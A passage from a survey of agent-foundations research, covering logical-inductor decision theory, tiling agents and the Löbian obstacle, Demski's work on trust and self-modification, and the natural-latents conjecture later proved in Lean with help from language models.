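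Another reader suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski answered that choosing which thoughts to avoid is an unsolved problem, and that the proof is so short that the agent would find it before its other beliefs became reliable. He preferred to let the agent learn its counterfactuals from experience. They would have to be accurate for the actions it takes, but they could contradict what logic implies about the actions it doesn't take. An agent that had often crossed such bridges safely could then expect a payoff of 10 and cross, but its expectations would no longer always agree with what it could prove.

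### Two obstacles for agents that learn

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) had already described what can go wrong when agents learn in this way. The agents take their probabilities from a logical inductor, the market that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. The first obstacle is that actions the agent doesn't take produce no evidence. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, one trader has most of the market's money. The trader bets that taking the ten will get the agent nothing and taking the five will get it $5, so the agent takes the five. The bet about the five wins, and the bet about the ten is called off because its condition didn't occur. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every round.

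A reader suggested adding rich traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. This wouldn't bankrupt the first trader, because its bet can lose only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. Another commenter noted that this example has a solution if the inductor assigns probability 1 to everything already proved, since the payoffs are easy to prove. But Garrabrant meant the example to represent problems in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to learn them.

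The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action with a small probability ε, so that it learns to take the ten almost every time. But the agent might try a disastrous action, and it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain by stealing on a random impulse, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the interviewer would detect a settled habit of stealing and reject the applicant.

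Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the five. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. An agent that almost always takes the five gets about $105. On the rare occasions when it tries the ten, the prediction is the same, so it gets about $110. It learns that the ten is better and gradually switches. The predictor learns to expect the ten, so the agent ends up with about $10. For the same reason, this kind of agent learns to defect against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

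These action problems all follow much the same pattern. The agent judges an action it won't take by what would have led to it, such as a successful proof search, a damaged circuit or a random trial. It then avoids the action, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen it deliberately. The chicken rule and random exploration make the action possible, but only by giving the agent a special reason to take it, which a troll or a predictor can respond to.

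Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when an agent learns something it would have been better off ignoring. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows the card, she loses only 25 cents. An agent using updateless decision theory never shows the card, because it chooses its policy as if it hadn't seen the card.

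In Garrabrant's version, a bit b takes the place of the card, and the agent knows its value before the predictor does. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the five when b is 0. It should take the ten when b is 1 and the five when b is 0. But it learns to take the ten in both cases, because it can't win the large reward once it knows b is 0, and when it knows b is 1 it can't change what it would have done if b were 0. As a result, it never gets the large reward.

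An ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to the probabilities it had before it learned b. But a logical inductor changes its prices as it calculates, and Garrabrant didn't know how to recover suitable earlier beliefs from them. Demski and Garrabrant add that a real agent has to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self may not have known enough to plan for them.

People who set such problems can easily say what would happen if the agent took each bill, because they have described a world with a place left open for any agent. The agent has to find that place from inside the world. *Embedded Agency* gives this as part of the reason that correct counterfactuals seem easy to write down but hard to define. Demski's more recent *Understanding Trust* (2025) leaves time and causality out of its general formalism, so whoever sets up a particular decision problem has to specify that changes an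 agent makes to itself affect only its future.

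## Agents that must trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another machine to carry on its work, must decide whether to trust its successor. The indifferent agent that built machinery without a shutdown command was one case. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the general problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted agents whose decision rules approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like a tile repeating across a floor. A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent that has it will not choose to remove it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reverses the question and asks when a predecessor will deliberately modify its successor, which is usually the same agent at a later time.

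### Proofs about a successor's proofs

In the 2013 work, an agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory T. It takes an action b only if it can prove b → G in T, that is, "if I do b, the goal will be achieved". Suppose the goal is that a dam never overflows. The agent can open a gate once it has proved that the dam will never overflow if it does so. Building a successor to run the dam is also an action, so it requires the same kind of proof.

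The agent can't get that proof by checking everything the successor will do. If it could work all that out in advance, it would hardly need a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that trust rest on general facts about how the successor decides, which they called the Vingean principle. If the successor also uses T, the argument goes as follows:

1. The successor does b only if it has proved b → G in T.
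2. So whatever b the successor does, T proves b → G.
3. To conclude that the dam is safe, the predecessor must prove in T that if T proves b → G, then b → G is true, for every b the successor might do.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves b → G itself for every such b.

These actions might include dynamiting the dam. T would prove that doing so keeps the dam from overflowing, and the agent would approve. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even though the predecessor wanted to rely only on T's proofs about the goal.

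### Ever weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, meaning that everything the weaker theory proves is true. Let P₀ be Peano arithmetic, let P₁ be P₀ plus the assumption that P₀ is sound, let P₂ be P₁ plus the assumption that P₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in P₃ can approve a successor that reasons in P₂, because Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when a theory has to prove its own soundness. That successor can approve one that reasons in P₁, which can approve one that reasons in P₀.

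An agent that uses P₀ can't approve another agent that uses P₀, so the designers must fix the number of generations at the start. Each successor can also prove less than its maker could, even though the machine is supposed to improve itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided running out of theories by constructing an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound. Fallenstein (2013) notes, however, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, that these theories are consistent but not sound, so they prove some false sentences. An agent that relies on one of those sentences may never do its job.

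### Leaving it to the next agent

Suppose a line of agents has the goal that at least one of them rings a bell. At each step, the current agent can ring it or leave it to its successor. Agent 0 uses T₀, agent 1 uses T₁, and so on. Each agent prefers to leave it to its successor, but does so only if it can prove that somebody will then ring the bell.

1. Agent 0 can read agent 1's code, so it knows that agent 1 will either ring the bell or leave it after proving in T₁ that somebody will ring it later.
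2. If agent 1 rings the bell, the goal is achieved.
3. If agent 1 leaves it, T₁ proves that somebody will ring it. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, so agent 0 concludes that somebody will.
4. Agent 0 has now proved that leaving the bell is safe, so it leaves it.
5. Agent 1 reasons about agent 2 in the same way, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on.

No agent ever rings the bell, a result called the procrastination paradox. Every agent follows its rule and has a valid proof in its own theory, but every proof's conclusion is false. The theories remain consistent because no finite number of steps without a ring contradicts the claim that some agent will eventually ring the bell. The paradox can't arise in a finite chain from P₃ down to P₀, because the last agent has no successor it can trust and must ring the bell itself.

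At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that are sound. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n, arithmetic can prove by calculation that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove the general statement that no n encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

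To show that T₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For that n the added axiom has a false condition, so Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory in this finite chain is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories must then be consistent too, which makes every added axiom true.

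Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for some goals. Suppose a computer could simulate a dam. If the claim "the dam never overflows" is false, the dam overflows at some moment, and a long enough calculation will confirm it. A theory that proved the claim could also prove the overflow, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false claim of this kind. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world".

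"Somebody will ring the bell" is different because a consistent theory can prove it even if nobody ever does. Agent 0 therefore can't complete step 3, so it rings the bell unless it finds some other proof. It could delegate if the bell had to ring by step 1,000, because a finite calculation can check that. Discounting the distant future can also discourage delay, but an agent that does so values a civilization that lasts long enough almost as much as one that lasts forever.

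| Chain of theories | What each proves about the next | Price |
|---|---|---|
| P₃, P₂, P₁, P₀ | It is sound | A fixed number of successors |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite chain | It is sound | The theories prove falsehoods, and the bell may never ring |
| Christiano and Fallenstein's infinite chain | It is consistent | It covers "this never happens" but not "this happens eventually" |

Christiano and Fallenstein's theories also get weaker at each step, but only slightly. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, a kind of infinite number, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. So from some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal, and an agent that starts there can have an arbitrarily long line of successors of similar strength.

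### From proof to expected utility

In April 2013, Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof repeatedly combines two provable sentences to get a third. If "provable" becomes "at least 99 percent probable", that step fails, because A and "A implies B" can each have probability 0.99 while B has only 0.98. An agent could therefore expect its successor's confident beliefs to be mostly right without being forced to believe every sentence. But Armstrong didn't prove that any such agent would trust its successor.

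*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* shows one difficulty in turning his observation into a theorem. The argument relies on the successor always taking the action it rates best, so it fails if the successor sometimes explores. But without exploration, some actions have a probability of zero, and the expected utility of taking them is undefined.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched the first positive results for updateless agents. They define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI deciding whether to let people make their own choices, which is part of corrigibility.

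Some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite parts of its policy. Each of these has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. The proof by Demski and his coauthors takes a few lines. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it, so fairness gives both the same expected utility. Some assumption of fairness is unavoidable, because otherwise an agent could lose utility simply for staying as it is. Schwarz's complaint about definitions of fairness has less force here, because nobody is using this one to compare rival theories.

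Demski and his coauthors didn't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation determines everything the agent will do. No part of the agent has to trust another, so the Vingean principle has nothing to apply to. They turned to UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. Their first theorem about it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good.

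### What the main theorem assumes

Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust* replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. Let EU(a) be the expected utility, under the agent's original beliefs, of responding to the present observation with a. For every self-modifying action m, the theorem states that

EU(m) ≤ max EU(a), over the available actions a that modify nothing.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
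| Limited Self-Modification | m fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response modifies nothing further |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | m is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the fixed response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whatever I later calculate to be my part of the best pair of actions" as from the best pair it could name |
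| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will do |

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that m has the same expected utility as a pair of ordinary actions, its twin now and the fixed response later, so m can do no better than the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent can do as well as the best pair by taking the best action now and leaving its later self to calculate the other half. Action Coordination implies that the later self will find that half by following UDT 1.0. The agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so supposing that it does leaves the expected utility unchanged. The expected utility of m is therefore no higher than that of the best ordinary action.

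Another example in the paper shows what Action Coordination excludes. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. Suppose that, at its first choice, it believes there is an 80 percent chance that its later self will press red, whatever it does now. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it would expect $10, so it would do that. The theorem holds only where UDT 1.0 has no such trouble coordinating with itself.

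Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding assumption because it requires an agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Suppose an agent without this knowledge values one later move at 10 and another at 8. Its later self will choose the better move, but the agent hasn't yet worked this out and thinks each choice equally likely. It expects 9 from leaving the choice open and 10 from forcing the better move, so it modifies itself for no benefit. Demski and his coauthors compare the required knowledge to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

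The limit on self-modification is also severe, because it excludes an agent that rewrites its whole decision procedure, which is the case that motivated the subject. Demski and his coauthors expect that later theorems can relax the limit, but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

### Agents that have to learn to trust themselves

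*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned continuation of Theorem 3, allows the agent's faith to fall short by ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, so no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. In the two-move example, ε is 1.

The manuscript then has the agent face the same choices repeatedly so that it can learn. It uses the framework from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which drops the usual assumption that an agent can perform every relevant calculation. Each hypothesis includes recommended actions and promised payoffs, and the agent can't keep undervaluing a hypothesis whose recommended actions yield the promised payoffs. Under further conditions, the average shortfall goes to zero.

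A low average shortfall is a weak guarantee when the effects of one lapse may be permanent. If the shortfall were 10 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and zero in all others, the average over the first million rounds would be only 0.00007. The agent would still have seven lapses in that time, and in any of those rounds it might prefer to rewrite itself.

Learning doesn't remove the need for coordination either. The manuscript's main version requires the agent's actions in the two situations to be independent. If they aren't, the agent can settle for the best outcome within a restricted set of cases, or commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. With enough exploration, it would discover that pressing green twice pays $10. But the learning agent chooses its two actions as a pair, which brings back some of the joint planning in UDT 1.1. The exploration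 result also assumes that each pair has a constant average payoff, which excludes cases like the five-and-ten problem with a predictor, where taking the ten paid less once it became a habit.

Demski took a different approach in *Communication & Trust*, his paper for a 2025 conference. His writing notes for the paper (2025) trace the approach to Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent might communicate with one another. His first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a special class whose effects are certain. In *Communication & Trust*, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to that disruption. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) calls this an incremental improvement.

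### Which beliefs to start from

All these results use the agent's original beliefs, as UDT requires. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent would be foolish to keep a commitment based on them.

Demski and his coauthors want a version of UDT for logical uncertainty that uses the results of its calculations whenever that is to its advantage. Their example, a variant of the counterfactual mugging, uses coin tosses in place of calculations. Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen,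 the agent should ignore them and pay. UDT 1.1 makes the right choice in both cases.

Nobody has yet found a satisfactory version. It isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. One could use the agent's complete list of beliefs, which in a logical inductor are prices, but a sentence stating all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences that make each day's change in prices an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list. Demski and his coauthors conjecture that these rules and some further conditions would allow a more realistic tiling theorem.

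Demski wrote *Coherent Care* (2026) while preparing his next tiling theorem. In it, he still defends UDT against causal and evidential decision theory, but he considers its need for original beliefs a real drawback. Someone has to supply those beliefs and decide, for instance, which mathematical truths they should include. The drawback seems especially serious when a person and an AI don't share concepts, because they then have no obvious common starting point.

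Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a MATS profile for research fellowship applicants, he now studies agents that do update on what they learn. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. In his 2026 project update, he places most of his hope in condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which might allow definitions of agency and corrigibility to still apply when an agent's concepts change.

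## Natural latents: a theorem lost and proved again, 2024 to 2026

Researchers are still working through condensation. Harwood's long essay *Condensation* (2026) covers only its motivation and definitions. The older, related theory of natural latents also concerns agents whose concepts may differ. In a probabilistic model, a latent is a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents can make identical predictions with very different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent can be translated into the other's. Their examples include a person and an AI, and a scientist who wants current concepts to carry over into later theories.

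### What makes a latent natural

Suppose someone rolls a biased die 500 times and then another 500 times. Call the two blocks of rolls X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the rolls, and Alice explains them with a latent Λ, the die's bias. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once Λ is known, one block says nothing more about the other.
2. Redundancy: either block alone is enough to work out Λ.

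The bias meets both conditions approximately. It fully explains why the blocks resemble each other, and either block gives a good estimate of it.

The main theorem is that if Bob's latent mediates between the blocks and Alice's is redundant across them, Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is because a latent that mediates must contain anything the blocks have in common, which includes Alice's latent. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about that side on average, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Any latent that fully explains the link between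 the batches must therefore leave no more uncertainty than that.

The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because the two blocks are independent once either is known. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, hers must be recoverable from either block alone, so it must be natural.

Wentworth and Lorell use two versions of the definition. Write H(A | B) for the average number of bits still needed to specify A when B is known, and I(A; B | C) for the number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. With an error of ε, the conditions are

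stochastic: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are each at most ε
deterministic: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are each at most ε.

The stochastic and deterministic versions differ in what they require for redundancy. After 500 rolls, an observer knows the die's bias to within a couple of percentage points, but not its later decimal places. The stochastic version requires only that, given one block of rolls, the other block add little information about the bias. The deterministic version requires that one block determine the latent almost completely, so the agent has to round the bias off.

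The stochastic version also lets an agent add irrelevant noise. Alice could define her latent as the bias together with the result of a private coin toss. The toss is independent of both blocks, so all three stochastic errors stay the same, but Bob can't recover it from his own latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) rules this out and obtains shorter proofs and a latent that is approximately unique apart from its labels. But some systems might have only the stochastic kind.

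### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Real agents never do, so Wentworth hoped to show that nearly equal predictions lead to nearly equivalent latents. He measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average cost of using Q to predict data that really come from P. In June 2024 he published a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024).

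A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either of the other's view.

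For Alice, X₁ is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the only error comes from the chance that the output is noise, in which case X₂ leaves a million bits unknown. That error is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty latent is natural, also with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits, while Bob's contains none. With longer channels and smaller probabilities, this mismatch grows exponentially compared with the divergence.

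Wentworth considered three responses: measuring closeness differently, requiring more of a natural latent, or having both agents look for latents in a single true distribution. In July he added a partial result about latents made by resampling, which means drawing new values at random in proportion to their probability given the data. These latents always carry over to some extent between similar distributions, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, requires a latent to remain natural under any weighting of a mixture of models. Such a latent is approximately natural in each model. Neither latent in the counterexample meets this condition, because each would have an error of about half a million bits if the two hypotheses had equal weight.

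Some readers doubted that the counterexample revealed a fault. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can overturn a theory of the brain, so a small amount of evidence should be able to change someone's concepts completely. The reader also suggested that a person with two incompatible hypotheses keeps a separate set of concepts for each, instead of looking for one latent that fits the blend. On that view, Alice and Bob have the same two sets of concepts and disagree only about which one applies. But the theorem would then need a rule for separating a blend into hypotheses, and the 2025 paper still assumes that the agents make the same predictions.

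### The conjecture and its first proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the deterministic version loses no generality. They conjectured that whenever two variables have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they also have a deterministic one with an error of roughly ε, where two or three times ε would be close enough. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. They said they might pay part of the prize for a counterexample.

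The conjecture is easy to prove when the error is zero. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of ten random bits that share their first five bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a deterministic natural latent. In general, an exact stochastic natural latent exists only if the possible values of X₁ and X₂ fall into matching groups, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each group. The group's label is then a deterministic natural latent.

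Approximate latents need not have this structure. A commenter on the bounty imagined 32 coins with evenly spaced biases from 0 to 1, each labelled with a five-bit number. Someone picks a coin and tosses it 200 times, then another 200 times. The full label exactly explains the dependence between the two results, but 200 tosses aren't enough to identify the label. The first bit, which records whether the coin favours heads, is nearly always clear from either result. But that bit doesn't explain why a coin that gave 20 heads the first time gives about 20 the second time. Dropping bits from the label improves redundancy but worsens mediation. A proof along these lines would have to show that some cut-off keeps both errors small.

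Wentworth and Lorell published a proof on 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first half of the proof resamples the latent. In the die example, this means picking a new value for the bias at random, according to each value's probability given X₁ alone. Once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about the new value, so one redundancy error falls to zero. Wentworth and Lorell had argued in an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, that the other redundancy error grows by a factor of at most 9.

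The second half takes a latent for which reducing any one error would increase another. Wentworth and Lorell were surprised to find that if two values of such a latent are compatible with the same observation, they give the same predictions, so one can merge them. After merging, each observation is compatible with only one value, so the latent is deterministic. They expected to build nearly all their later work on this result and to largely abandon stochastic latents. They then wrote their September 2025 paper around the deterministic version.

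### A fault in the approximation

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves. When it closed, they decided to study the proof and improve its constant. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in the argument for the factor of 9, which had three steps:

1. Dilute the latent by replacing it, most of the time, with a blank symbol. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
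2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Get from one distribution to the other by a path with three legs, each of length at most √ε. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

The second step fails because the approximation requires the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions to be close to 1. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand under P and one in a billion under Q. The KL divergence is then about 6.4 times what the approximation gives. Diluting both by a factor of 1,000 makes the difference between the two probabilities tiny, but their ratio is still a million, so the approximation is still wrong by a factor of about 6.4.

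Gillen and Harwood had found the flaw through a numerical example in which the error grew more than tenfold. One of them spent a day looking for a bug in his code before he doubted the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples and attributed them to rounding errors. Some of the cases involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, so the four switched to software that calculates to any precision. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened the example until the error could grow without limit, which meant that no larger constant could fix the step.

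It was a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense, because the conjecture might still be true. But Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80 percent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. After an evening's exchange with a language model, they proved a related inequality: imposing both redundancy conditions in turn introduces no more error than the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. That inequality averages over the original distribution, but the resampling step needs an average over the resampled distribution, where rare outcomes can become much more common.

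### A different measure of error

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell proved the resampling step with a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

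Its square root is a true distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. The three-legged path therefore works without any approximation. If the original errors are ε₁ and ε₂ for redundancy and ε₃ for mediation, resampling from X₁ reduces the first to zero and leaves the other two at no more than

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)².

When the original errors are all equal, each bound is nine times the original error, the factor that the earlier proof had promised.

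Lorell wasn't sure that he and Wentworth should adopt the new measure, because it looked somewhat ad hoc and he wanted a better reason for it than that the proof worked. One reader objected that the KL divergence is asymmetric for good reason, since it measures the extra loss from using a false distribution to predict data from a true one. Another reader thought the theory needed exactly this measure of loss, since minds should prefer concepts that let them predict with little loss.

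The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, however large the system. By this measure, Alice and Bob's predictions about the million-bit channel are almost as far apart as any two distributions can be, so they no longer refute the idea that similar predictions lead to similar latents. Wentworth had considered this kind of change in 2024, but he wanted to connect the theory to thermodynamics, and the KL divergence suits that purpose. Changing the measure without an independent reason would be close to monster-barring. The original conjecture, which used the KL divergence, remained open.

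### Evidence without a proof

Gillen and Harwood spent the next few months trying to prove or refute the conjecture. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026), published that January, they compared the lowest total error that a computer search found for each kind of latent. When X₁ and X₂ are fair bits, the deterministic total is at most about 1.82 times the stochastic total. Longer searches with three-valued variables gave ratios of around 1.79.

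Their worst case is close to one in which X₂ agrees with X₁ 89 percent of the time. A constant latent is perfectly redundant but leaves the dependence between the bits unexplained, while a copy of X₁ explains it but is hard to recover from X₂. A noisy latent can be a compromise between these two. When the bits agree, it takes their common value 95 percent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is 0 or 1 at random.

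| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (deterministic) | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of X₁ (deterministic) | 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy report (stochastic) | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

The ratio of 0.50 to 0.275 is about 1.82. Gillen and Harwood nearly proved that this is the limit for two fair bits, but they had shown only that no small change improves their best stochastic latent.

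The conjecture is hard to refute by example, because one must rule out every deterministic latent. A commenter on the bounty had described two bits for which seven natural candidates all had more than five times the stochastic error. An eighth candidate, which records whether both bits are 1, reduced the factor to about 2.5.

Gillen and Harwood also tried to show that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among three simple latents: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. That would have proved the conjecture. A reader disproved the bound with two strings that share their first half and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but if each string has 2k bits, all three simple latents have an error of k bits. The counterexample ruled out this route to a proof but didn't count against the conjecture. Gillen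 and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

### 1771

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program, called the kernel, checks every step. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to write it. The theorem covers any two variables with finitely many values. It states that some function Γ of X₁ and X₂ satisfies

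I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ, with C = 1771.

The theorem compares sums of errors, but it also implies the original conjecture with a larger constant. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, each deterministic error is at most 3 × 1771 × ε, or 5,313ε. This factor is far larger than the 2 or 3 in the bounty. If each stochastic error is a thousandth of a bit, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 5.3 bits each, which is useless unless the latent contains much more information than that.

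Readers then used their own AI models to work on the constant. Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, reduced it to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. Another Lean proof shows that the constant can't be below 1.948. This bound is higher than the 1.82 from the January searches and the 1.838 that Lorell had expected from his own tests, so both had missed the worst cases. A contributor using mainly GPT-5.6 also proved a version for any number of variables, with a constant that depends on that number.

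### A stronger version fails

One contributor disliked adding the errors, because good redundancy could then offset a deterministic latent's poor mediation. He wanted a guarantee that some deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error at most a constant multiple of the stochastic one's. A reader posted a refutation by Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's models, that is short enough to check by hand.

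As before, X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ agrees with it 89 percent of the time. The stochastic latent copies X₁ with probability λ and is otherwise blank. When λ is 0.01, its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, slightly more than 0.495, so the stronger version excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.5 bits, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's total. In general the ratio is 1/λ, so no constant factor is large enough for every λ.

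The stochastic latent has an advantage here because a coin toss can determine whether it copies or carries no information. It can therefore reach any compromise between the two, while a deterministic latent is limited to one or the other.

The theorem about sums still holds. In this example both totals are 0.5 bits, so the constant latent does as well as the stochastic one. The refutation also depends on allowing no slack in mediation. If the deterministic latent may have up to twice the stochastic latent's mediation error, the constant latent is allowed whenever λ is at most 0.5, and for larger λ the ratio 1/λ is below 2. This example therefore can't refute the looser version, which nobody has proved. The contributor agreed that his original version was false and began working on a weaker one.

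### What the kernel checks

The programmer Adam Langley explains in *We have proof automation now* (2026) why people can leave such proofs to language models. In principle, once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists. The kernel will reject an invalid step no matter who wrote it. It would have caught the mistake that several people missed when they read the 2025 resampling argument.

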